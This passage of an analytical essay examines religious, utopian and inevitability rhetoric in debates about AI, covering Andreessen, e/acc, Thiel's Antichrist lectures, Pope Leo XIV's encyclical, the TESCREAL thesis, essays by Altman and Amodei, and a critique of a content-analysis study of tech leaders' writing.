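Andreessen uses the language of gospels and creeds much as preachers do, to announce something and to bring people in. He invites everyone to join, adds that "the water is warm", and promises to help people escape mistaken values. A creed also lets him state very different claims with equal confidence. He uses "We believe" to introduce both the claim that markets lift people out of poverty, which has a lot of evidence behind it, and the claim that an "intelligence takeoff" is near, which in 2023 was a forecast.

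Marc Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Alchemists hoped that the stone would turn cheap metals into gold and perhaps prolong life. Engineers make computer chips from silicon, which comes from sand, so the comparison is a neat way to express wonder at the chips. His arguments don't depend on it. Nobody ever found the stone, so a sceptic could use the comparison too.

Faith matters more in the founding notes of e/acc. Beff and bayeslord write that the movement is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and hastening the "advent" of its limit, the technocapital singularity. They also argue that society is too complex for anyone to model. If so, nobody can predict that it will turn out well when left alone, so their confidence has to rest partly on trust, and "faith" is an honest word for that. But they put the "will of the universe" in quotation marks,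 which suggests they don't think the universe literally wants anything.

Accelerationists and their critics both call superintelligent AI a "machine god", usually as a joke. (In the war game Warhammer 40,000, an order of engineer-priests worships a deity of that name.) But in 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church for an AI deity. He defended the word "god" to Wired in 2017, saying that if something is a billion times smarter than the smartest human, "what else are you going to call it?" A few years later he closed the church and gave its money to a civil rights fund.

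The best evidence of what people mean by religious language is what they say and do elsewhere. Andreessen praises markets for diverting people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions". He says he believes in neither Utopia nor Apocalypse, and he calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy" that leaves room for religion. He is borrowing a religious style, and his economic arguments would be the same without it. Levandowski set up an organisation, which is some evidence that he was serious. Thiel identifies as a Christian, has presented his ideas to theologians who were likely to object, and takes some of his premises from the Bible, so his religious language is more than decoration for a point about regulation.

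### Thiel on the Antichrist

Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for governments, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco for ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit. Somebody leaked recordings, and the fullest account of them is Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power shortly before the end of the world. Thiel's argument about him runs roughly as follows:

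1. Modern technology could cause a catastrophe, so people are frightened.
2. Frightened people will accept a government strong enough to protect them. The Antichrist will therefore rise "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's First Letter to the Thessalonians.
3. To stop dangerous science everywhere, that government would have to rule the whole world.
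4. Nobody could escape or overthrow such a government, so it would be worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, a repost of a WIRED article, describes an earlier lecture in which Thiel accepted that nuclear war, environmental disaster and runaway AI were real threats. But he thinks the cure is more dangerous. He told the San Francisco audience that the Antichrist would have looked like a mad scientist in past centuries, but today is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Thiel called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who "argue for world government to stop science".

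None of the three wants to stop all science. Thunberg told the United States Congress in 2019 to listen to the scientists. Yudkowsky wants to ban one branch of computing. Gizmodo pointed out that Thiel used to fund him. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom often recommends hurrying towards superintelligence and pausing only at the end.

Thiel's worry about world government has more basis, and he did not invent it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if a future invention allowed a few people to destroy a city cheaply. He concluded that civilisation might then survive only with intensive surveillance and much stronger global governance, though he presented this as a hypothesis and discussed its dangers.

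It is less clear that a treaty on AI would lead to a tyrannical world state. Every country has joined the 1987 ozone agreement without creating one. A treaty on advanced AI would be more intrusive, because inspectors would need to know where large numbers of chips were and what they were being used for. If better algorithms later allowed people to build dangerous systems with less hardware, the inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. Supporters of a ban should count this against it. But Thiel doesn't estimate how likely a treaty is to end in tyranny, or compare that with the chance of catastrophe without one. By calling the tyranny the Antichrist, he presents it as the worst possible outcome, much as people can do with the catastrophe by calling it "extinction".

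Some of his other evidence is weaker. He finds signs of an "Antichrist-like system" in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, and complains that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". Governments sometimes abuse these powers, but they also use them against fraud and tax evasion.

### How theologians answered

One of the most careful replies to Thiel predates the lectures and comes from Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian theologian who has known him since the early 1990s. It concerns the katechon, or "restrainer", a mysterious figure in Second Thessalonians who holds back the lawless one. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, identified the restrainer with a Christian empire. Thiel calls America the natural candidate for both the restrainer and the Antichrist.

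In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) argues that a restrainer, or katechon, is a human force that uses some violence to prevent more. Societies may need one, but treating it as holy gives an empire a blessing it doesn't deserve. In March 2024, for example, a council chaired by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church declared the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and Russia a katechon. Palaver also points out that a restrainer promises security, which is what Paul warned the Thessalonians about. The verse that Thiel turns against regulators therefore also counts against his own candidate for the role. Palaver credits Thiel with seeing how easily the restrainer could become the Antichrist, but thinks he still puts too much hope in a Christian ruler. René Girard, the Stanford thinker who influenced them both, came to believe that ordinary people who renounce violence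 do more to hold back the worst.

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised the Vatican on AI, accuses Thiel of "political heresy". According to Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*, Benanti says Thiel sees salvation only in a despotic world government. That is hard to reconcile with the lectures, in which Thiel fears such a government. Benanti makes a stronger case against Palantir, whose software helps states watch and predict what people do. If a global tyrant would need surveillance, it is fair to ask why Thiel worries more about Thunberg than about his own company's products.

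Other reactions were blunter. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, says he flopped at a confidential event at the University of Innsbruck, to which the organisers invited about twenty theologians. Its article, *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, relays an Austrian magazine's account of the event. In a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied drily that, as he understood it, Christian authorities from several denominations consider Thiel's view incompatible with conventional belief.

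Thiel has defenders. Appia Institute's *Peter Thiel & Co.’s Need for Theology* (2026) complains that his critics in Rome, where he repeated the lectures in March 2026, derided him instead of engaging with someone who was looking for theology. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, asks readers to "consider the source" and mentions Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Donald Trump. But skill at picking companies and candidates is weak evidence that he can interpret the apostle Paul.

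In July 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay in the religious journal First Things about Pope Benedict XVI, who they say believed he was living at the end of time. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) includes long extracts from it. Thiel and Wolfe ask whether Benedict thought that his successor, Francis, was the Antichrist. They call the theory tempting but conclude that he suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who hoped that a shared global ethic would bring peace between nations.

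Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere, but argues that it ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule with a servant of the Antichrist. That is slightly too strong, because Thiel thinks most of these servants don't know what they are serving, so he could still agree that a particular safety test was harmless. But anyone who accepts his framework will be suspicious of the test before reading it.

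### Pope Leo XIV and his critics

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and told the cardinals within days that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical on workers and capital, and the new pope thought that AI raised similar questions. That November he wrote on X that technological innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation", and asked people who build AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Andreessen mocked the post, according to TORCH, a humanities centre at Oxford. He later deleted his reply.

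Leo signed his own encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released the text, about 42,000 words long, ten days later (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *‘The Grand Humbling’*, published in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that openly supports the pope, says he asks builders to choose between Babel, where people raised a tower out of pride, and Jerusalem, where people rebuilt the walls together. He calls for AI to be "disarmed", devotes a section to accelerationist rhetoric, and notes that even developers have "only a limited understanding" of how their systems work.

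Advocates of rapid AI development responded to the encyclical in different ways. J.D. Vance, the Catholic vice president, who had warned Europe in 2025 against excessive regulation of AI, called it "very profound". Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job. Dean Ball, who had helped write the White House AI plan, told an interviewer that it was "a deeply anti-American screed" in favour of technocratic regulation, as quoted by Whelan in *The Week in AI*. In a longer reply, Ball wrote that people are building machines that will surpass them at the kinds of thought they most value, and that the Church should help them find meaning in that situation instead of denying that AI can "really" do such things. Most heads of the big technology companies said nothing in public.

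David Sacks warned that governments would turn any sweeping power over AI into surveillance and control, and called this "the real alignment problem". His argument is close to Thiel's but does not invoke the Antichrist. It is also easier to test, because anyone can read a bill and see what powers it grants. For example, making a few large companies publish their safety tests would give officials very little ability to watch citizens, while making every computer report what it was running would give them a great deal.

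Thiel went further at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, saying that Leo was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent" because the encyclical might slow America down but would not influence China's leaders. National Catholic Reporter reported that the audience laughed. The church historian Massimo Faggioli told the paper that the remark sounded to him like a wartime mentality, in which anyone who isn't working with us is working for the enemy.

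### Technology and salvation

Historians noticed this mixture of technology and religion long before e/acc. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), David Noble traced it to medieval monks who came to believe that the practical arts could help restore the perfection Adam had lost. He followed the idea through Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI. He thought the link was historical and often literal, since many of the inventors he described were devout. This history helps explain why people in the West, including those who have never been religious, readily use religious language when they write about technology, but it doesn't show that a particular engineer today shares the monks' hopes.

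In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci found that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the present world is corrupt or limited, a radically better one is coming, and people will enter it in new bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a machine or a computer simulation. Geraci argued that these promises also brought prestige and money to robotics and AI research. That gives authors a practical reason to use such language, even if they sincerely believe what they write.

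In a 2020 article, Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, collected tweets from people who weren't selling anything but said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for instance when a website had promoted their work. Many of the tweets were jokes, but the jokes work because algorithms affect things that matter to people in ways they can't see. Religious language seems to suit such systems, whatever people believe about God.

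### One family of beliefs?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres claim descent as well as resemblance. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a "bundle" of seven ideologies, and they published their main paper on it in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to improve the human body and mind), extropianism (an optimistic Californian version of transhumanism), singularitarianism (working towards a technological singularity), cosmism (spreading minds through space), rationalism (here, an online community that tries to reason better), effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority).

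Gebru and Torres argue that these groups share founders, ideas and an origin in 20th-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They say all the groups look forward to a utopia made possible by artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Accelerationists expect it soon, while doomers fear that AGI will kill everyone first. Both, they argue, use these enormous stakes to justify building systems too general for anyone to test properly, and draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms.

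Part of this is right. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a president of the British Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky began as a kind of accelerationist and co-founded an institute in 2000 to bring about the singularity. He changed course after deciding that a superintelligent machine would not be kind by default. The two camps also both assume that AI could become far more capable than people, and their dispute will seem strange to anyone who rejects that assumption.

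Critics object that the acronym groups together people who have little in common. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, says Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes call the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory and argue that some of the seven doctrines contradict one another. Danyl McLauchlan, a New Zealand writer, notes that effective altruists who give their money to the poor are astounded to be described as part of a eugenics plot. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the account "highly polemical" and says it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

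Thiel, who is sometimes placed in the bundle, also fits it badly, since he is a Christian who calls Bostrom and Yudkowsky servants of the Antichrist. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear AI after careers in machine learning, not through any of the seven groups. Gebru and Torres could reply that related groups can still disagree, and that people can pick up a group's ideas without joining it. But if agreement and bitter disagreement both count as evidence that the groups are related, it is hard to say what would count against the thesis.

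A shared origin is also weak evidence about whether a belief is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, whose theorem the founders of e/acc cite, invented much of modern statistics, and all three were committed eugenicists. Researchers have good reason to look for eugenic assumptions in work of that period, but the correlation coefficient is still a valid statistical tool.

### Cults on both sides

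Nathalie Maréchal (2026) describes a "cult of AI" in her September essay *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. Its members expect an all-knowing machine, hope to upload their minds and merge with it, and believe they have a duty to build it as fast as possible. Maréchal used to think such ideas too silly to discuss, but changed her mind in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power". One of her examples is SpaceX, whose public share offering in June 2026 relied largely on the claim that superintelligence was near.

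Maréchal is right to demand scrutiny of beliefs on which companies and governments stake so much money, but she combines claims that need separate answers. Researchers routinely test whether AI systems are becoming more capable, but nobody can yet test whether a copied mind would be the same person. An investor could accept the first claim and think the second absurd. Maréchal also attributes one "ultimate objective" to the whole industry, the replacement of human labour and democracy, though its leaders disagree in public about how fast to go and who should be in charge.

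Andreessen made the same charge against the AI-risk movement three years earlier, writing in his June 2023 essay that it had the hallmarks of a millenarian cult, meaning one that expects the world as we know it to end soon. A cult in the ordinary sense has a controlling leader, cuts members off from outsiders and punishes those who leave. The best evidence that the movement fits this description comes from its fringes. The Zizians, for example, are a small group that broke away from the rationalists, and prosecutors have charged some of its members with murder. It would be unfair to judge everyone who worries about AI by them. E/acc doesn't look much like a cult either, since anyone can join or leave by editing a Twitter profile.

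Even an accurate comparison with religion wouldn't refute a forecast. J. Robert Oppenheimer named the first atomic test Trinity, probably with a religious poem by John Donne in mind, and later said that the explosion had reminded him of a line of Hindu scripture. The bomb worked because the physics behind it was sound. Thousands of Americans wrongly expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, because a preacher called William Miller had worked out the year from the Bible. Comparing the religious words that each group used would not have shown which prediction was right. A belief may also be true even if it gives people hope, company or money.

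The comparison with religion is more useful for explaining how people behave, including commitment that salaries alone don't explain. Money still accounts for some of that commitment, especially among people who own shares. In 2023 The Atlantic reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI" and burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI with bad aims. People also use shared rituals like these, and shared jokes, to recognize who belongs. Once a label is part of somebody's identity, conceding a point to a "decel" or an accelerationist can feel like disloyalty.

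Resistance to counter-evidence is harder to establish. The classic study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Leon Festinger and colleagues joined a small group near Chicago that expected a great flood in December 1954. They reported that when no flood came, the most committed members believed more strongly and began to seek converts. But in 2025 Thomas Kelly, working from archives, argued that the researchers had interfered with the group, and that members had sought converts before the date and mostly gave up the belief afterwards.

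Checking how each camp handles evidence is better than assuming that believers never learn. Yudkowsky gave up his early accelerationism when he came to think it was mistaken. The founders of e/acc should also answer Andreessen's question about what would prove them wrong. In their notes, they name no event that would count against the process they have faith in. If progress slows, they can blame regulators, and if an AI system causes a disaster, they can say that variety requires accepting such disasters.

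## How do promises of an abundant and inevitable future persuade?

Some heads of AI companies make promises as large as any preacher's, but they describe them as engineering and sometimes attach dates, so other people can check them. Two of the best-known examples are by Sam Altman of OpenAI. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) predicted that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". He expected a repaired climate, a space colony and a complete understanding of physics to eventually seem ordinary. He also wrote that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away, a forecast that made the headline of Morris's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (2024). Nine months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman switched to the present tense and used the image of a black hole's edge, beyond which nothing can return: "We are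 past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Both essays combine two claims, that AI will make life wonderful and that its arrival is inevitable. Neither claim implies the other, since something inevitable can be bad, like death, and something wonderful, like world peace, may never happen.

### Why the two claims work well together

Someone who believes that the future will be both abundant and inevitable has no reason to resist it and no hope of stopping it, and can only decide how to prepare. A promise of abundance alone may lead readers to ask what sacrifices it will require and whether it will ever come, while a claim of inevitability alone may alarm them.

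Psychologists have some evidence that people view a change more favorably when they are told it is certain. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons gave people an argument for lower speed limits in cities. They told some participants that the new limits were definitely coming, and others that the limits would come only if politicians voted for them. Compared with people who had read nothing about a decision, the first group liked the idea more and the second group liked it less. People seem to accept restrictions they can't avoid and resent those they might still stop. The study was about speed limits, not superintelligence, so it is only suggestive here, but it gives advocates a reason to say "will" instead of "probably will".

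Other people may present a forecast as certain even when the advocate doesn't. Altman never calls AI inevitable in *The Gentle Singularity*, and he qualifies his dated forecasts with words such as "likely" and "may". But TechRadar reported that he had revealed how artificial general intelligence was "now inevitable", though his black hole metaphor does imply that there is no turning back.

Several commentators noticed that Altman was trying to persuade. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please! by a supporter of rapid growth, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and notes that his title makes superintelligence sound manageable. The Algorithmic Bridge reads the 2024 essay as addressed partly to investors. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is reassuring people when the default outcome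 is "for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and sums up its thesis as "all upside".

Altman warns that "whole classes of jobs" will go away, and he wants researchers to solve alignment before anyone spreads superintelligence widely. His 2024 essay also concedes that the story won't be entirely positive. But his argument that things will turn out well despite these problems is weak. "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems," he writes in 2024. Deep learning does work, which is a good reason to expect AI systems to become more capable, but a poor reason to expect that people will keep control of them or share the proceeds, because those problems don't shrink automatically as models improve.

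### If it is inevitable, why argue for it?

Nobody writes essays in favour of the sunrise, and Altman's efforts to win people over fit as badly with certainty as Verdon's campaigning does.

Ancient philosophers discussed a similar puzzle, the lazy argument, which says that if a sick man is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so he has no reason to call one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that fate may have settled both that the man will call the doctor and that he will recover because of it. An accelerationist can likewise say that AI is certain to come, partly through the work of people persuaded by essays like Altman's. This is consistent, but opponents' efforts are then among the causes too, so nobody can tell them that resistance is futile.

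The claim that an AI future is inevitable can mean that somebody will eventually build very capable AI, that it will arrive this decade, or that everybody will benefit. The first is quite plausible, since many countries have the knowledge and the motive. The other two need separate arguments, and Altman himself treats the last as conditional. In *The Intelligence Age* he warns that without enough infrastructure, AI will be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. He therefore wants abundant chips and energy.

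Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) treats Altman's claim that scarcity would favour the rich as an admission that the new age might have distribution problems. The claim is also a pitch, because OpenAI was looking for chips and energy at the time. Altman may well be right about scarcity, but plenty of abundant goods are still badly distributed. For example, the world grows enough food for everybody, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry.

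### A vision that depends on choices

A few weeks after *The Intelligence Age*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much longer account of a good future. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He then supposes that it arrives and asks what could happen in the following five to ten years. His answers include defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty.

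Amodei, too, writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, because market forces drive them, unless the risks derail everything. He says this is why he usually talks about the risks, which people's actions can change a great deal. Altman and Amodei therefore start from a similar belief about the technology but draw different lessons about where effort is needed.

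Amodei also explains what would slow the good future down. Cells grow at their own speed, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits limit how fast people can change things. He borrows the idea of marginal returns to a factor of production from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, more intelligence helps only where a lack of it is holding back progress. He expects high returns in biology, where a handful of discoveries by a few talented people have driven much of the progress, and lower returns in economic development, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way.

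He is accordingly less confident. He calls 20 per cent annual growth in poor countries "a dream scenario" and says it won't happen by default. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income of about $2,000 a head would reach $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, roughly China's level today. Population growth would slow the rise per head somewhat, so reaching that level would probably take ten years or more even in this scenario. On politics, he sees no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy, and some reason to fear that it helps propaganda and surveillance. He says that if people want AI to support individual rights, "we are going to have to fight for that outcome".

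This kind of optimism is more useful because a reader can see which parts of the vision need a policy. But some of the older kind remains. Near the end, Amodei suggests that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run, and that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, at least "as a statistical tendency". That is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely. He also thinks regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight. If he is right, societies can hold back a technology that works, for better or worse, which is evidence against inevitability in general.

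AI companies can also hold AI back, at least for a while. In July 2026 Altman, looking past superintelligence, told an interviewer that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" (Fortune, 2026). Two months later he backed the call for a slowdown. That same month his company, OpenAI, shelved a model it had planned to release in October, because it had fallen short in alignment tests ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", Reuters, September 2026). A delay of a few months shows that companies choose their pace, though not that anyone could stop AI for good. Many people also believe a foreign rival would make such a choice pointless.

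### Shared pictures of the future

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar who studies science and politics, calls visions like these sociotechnical imaginaries. She defines them as "publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that a group shares, that institutions have made stable, and that science and technology seem able to bring about. Institutions have to build the vision into their budgets and plans, and people have to keep presenting it in public.

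The abundant AI future meets these conditions fairly well. Axios traces it to science fiction, above all to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which technology has freed everyone from material want and people still look for meaning. Amodei also discusses a Culture novel, though he had resolved to avoid science fiction. Altman's title has since become the name of an OpenAI blog, which Dean Ball (2026) launched in August 2026 with *Introducing Intelligence Age*. The blog is for a team that studies how to restructure a free society while preserving individual rights. Ball opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain power, which is much more anxious than anything in Altman's essay. A shared vision can evidently unite people who worry about different parts of it.

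Nick Land and his colleagues at Warwick used the word "hyperstition", from "hyper" and "superstition", for an idea that becomes true partly because people believe it. The sociologist Robert Merton had described something similar in 1948, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Merton regarded this as a trap that societies should learn to escape, while Land's circle thought people could bring it about on purpose.

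Forecasts about AI can work this way because large models need many people to commit money at once. Suppose a system costs $10 billion to build and a hundred investors could each put in $100 million. Each will invest if they expect the others to, but if they expect the others to hold back, nobody invests and the sceptics turn out to be right. A confident public forecast can persuade them all to invest, and so get the system built, without any change in the technical facts. Skilled people face a similar choice, since a young researcher would rather join a field that is about to matter.

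The way AI improves strengthens the effect further. Altman writes that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", meaning with more computing power and data. Money buys computing power, so when belief in AI attracts investment, it leads fairly directly to better models, which attract more belief. He calls the result "a flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout". By October 2026, five American companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, most of it on AI, according to "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (The Next Web, October 2026). Revenue, rivalry and the models' real abilities also contributed to these commitments, and nobody has measured how much forecasts like Altman's added.

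Confident forecasts have sometimes helped to bring about the future they describe, and sometimes failed to. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies planned by the forecast, suppliers timed their new machines to match, and it held for decades. Facebook tried something similar in 2021, when it renamed itself Meta after the metaverse, a virtual world in which people were supposed to work and socialise. It spent tens of billions of dollars, but few people came. Belief in a forecast can attract money for an attempt, but the technology still has to work and customers still have to want it.

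Hype has been part of AI from the beginning. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) recall that John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. They argue that the field still benefits from words that have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. A company can let the public hear the everyday meaning and fall back on the technical one when challenged, a practice they call "glosslighting". They stress that this can happen without any intention to deceive.

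Visions of the future may also reach AI systems directly, because companies train language models on what people write. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, studied two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus that ranged over Buddhism, hyperstition and the end of the world. They traced much of the imagery to scripture, science fiction and the posts of small online communities. Two conversations can't show whether such stories change how a model behaves in ordinary work.

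Once the money is committed, it becomes harder to change course. Researchers who compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany called this a "lock-in" effect, in which investments must earn returns and promises must be fulfilled. The cycle can also reverse. Reuters reported in "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (November 2026) that the Bank had warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. If investors lost faith, spending would fall and progress would probably slow, which would appear to justify their doubts.

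### Measuring faith in technology

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to count how often utopia and inevitability appear together. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive and often uncritical trust that technology is the best way to solve social problems.

Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people who have great power over AI, most of them heads of leading companies or partners in large investment firms. He found 32 suitable texts by them and kept two each from the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025. He excluded Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had published nothing long enough.

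He then labelled individual sentences with codes. Twelve of his codes mark expressions of the doctrine, and ten mark ways of responding to a concern about AI. Each has a weight of 1 or 2.

| What the sentence does | Counts as | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a near-utopia, credits technology with near-magical power, or treats it as the driver of progress or the answer to everything | Pro | 2 |
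| Treats a social problem as a technical one, or puts efficiency first | Pro | 1 |
| Meets a concern with a technical solution, or dismisses or minimises it | Pro | 2 |
| Justifies, refutes or reframes a concern, changes the subject, or mentions that others have raised it | Pro | 1 |
| Meets a concern with a non-technical solution | Anti | 2 |
| Admits a risk | Anti | 1 |
| Contradicts a tenet of the doctrine | Anti | Same as the tenet |

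The totals are per thousand words, so that long and short texts are comparable, and they give two scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = (the smaller of pro and anti) / (pro + anti)

In Pérez-Urbina's example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress and four that put efficiency first, or three and two per thousand words. Weighted by 2 and 1, these rates give a score of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If responses to concerns add another 2, the pro total is 10. With an anti total of 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5/15, or 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for one in which the two sides are equal.

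The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the spread was wide. Andreessen's two texts were extreme one-sided advocacy, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored strongly away from the doctrine. In ten of the 14 texts, the author both promised a near-utopia and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13, the author admitted a risk and then responded in technology's favour, for example by proposing a technical fix. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which Pérez-Urbina found no admitted risk. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became less balanced.

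Pérez-Urbina puts *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder category, "benign techno-optimism", because Amodei combines high hopes with non-technical remedies and denies that technology guarantees progress. He warns that this milder style could also shield an industry that wants to supervise itself.

### What the count can bear

The finding about ten texts is useful because anyone can check whether the essays contain the two claims, but the rest needs more caution.

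Pérez-Urbina is the study's only author, and he reports no second coder. Researchers who label texts usually have two people do it separately and publish how often they agreed, because readers can differ over whether a passage is "utopian" or "hopeful". He openly describes himself as a "concerned techno-optimist" and the paper as an argument against the doctrine, and that stance makes a second coder more desirable. He also misquotes the sentence he analyses most closely. In his version Altman promises shared prosperity "to an unimaginable degree today", whereas Altman wrote "to a degree that seems unimaginable today". The slip is small, but this kind of close reading depends on exact wording. Grosser (2024), who blacked out most of a printout of the essay and left many instances of the word "more", preserves the original sentence.

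The author chose the weights himself, and the scores depend on them. If treating technology as the driver of progress had a weight of 1 in his example, the pro total would fall from 10 to 7 and adherence from 5 to 2. He says the weights reflect how central or forceful each kind of statement is, and that the scores are rough guides that shouldn't be taken as measures of belief. This defence is reasonable if the scores are used to choose passages to read closely, but less so if they are used to rank people.

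The treatment of safety measures is a bigger problem. Suppose an executive writes that AI might help someone make a weapon, so the company has built a filter to block such requests. Admitting the risk adds 1 to the anti side and the filter adds 2 to the pro side, so the executive scores as more devoted to technology than if he had said nothing. The scheme gives a technical safeguard the same weight as dismissing the danger as fear-mongering, and twice the weight of attacking the critic. Technical fixes can be real safety measures, as seat belts are, though some are excuses for avoiding harder political questions. Much of the work on AI safety consists of technical measures that the people most worried about AI are asking for.

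This also greatly weakens the finding about 13 texts. The finding covers every text in which an author admits a risk, including Amodei's remarks on the safety policy, which scored among the most critical in the collection. People who raise a problem in public usually also say what they would do about it. Readers can't use a pattern found in the most cautious text and in most of the enthusiastic ones to judge which admissions of risk are sincere.

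The evidence for a trend over time is also weak. Of the authors whose scores rose, only Pichai and Khosla had several years between their two texts. Altman's were published two months apart, Andreessen's four months and Amodei's eleven. Pérez-Urbina also preferred pairs of different types, such as a blog post and a newspaper article, which makes a difference in tone more likely. Pichai's first text is an article on why AI needs regulation, and his second accompanied a summit on AI's opportunities, so his higher score could reflect a change of mind or only a change of subject.

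Pérez-Urbina similarly notes that four of the top five texts in several categories appeared after the launch of ChatGPT. But 10 of the 14 texts in the collection did too, so we would expect three or four of any five to be that recent by chance alone. He acknowledges that the study can't show whether any of this persuades readers, and suggests experiments to find out.

### Andreessen beside his opponents

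Optimists aren't alone in talking as if the future were settled. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. It examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses in that future, what part science plays, and how much human choice can change.

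They concluded that all three were deterministic. In Andreessen's manifesto, free markets and technology lead to abundance unless regulators interfere. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement, superintelligence leads to extinction unless governments build an "off switch" and use it. In the text from Gebru's institute, AI deepens existing injustice unless communities take control of it. Each group sees a single course of events and treats its own programme as the only alternative.

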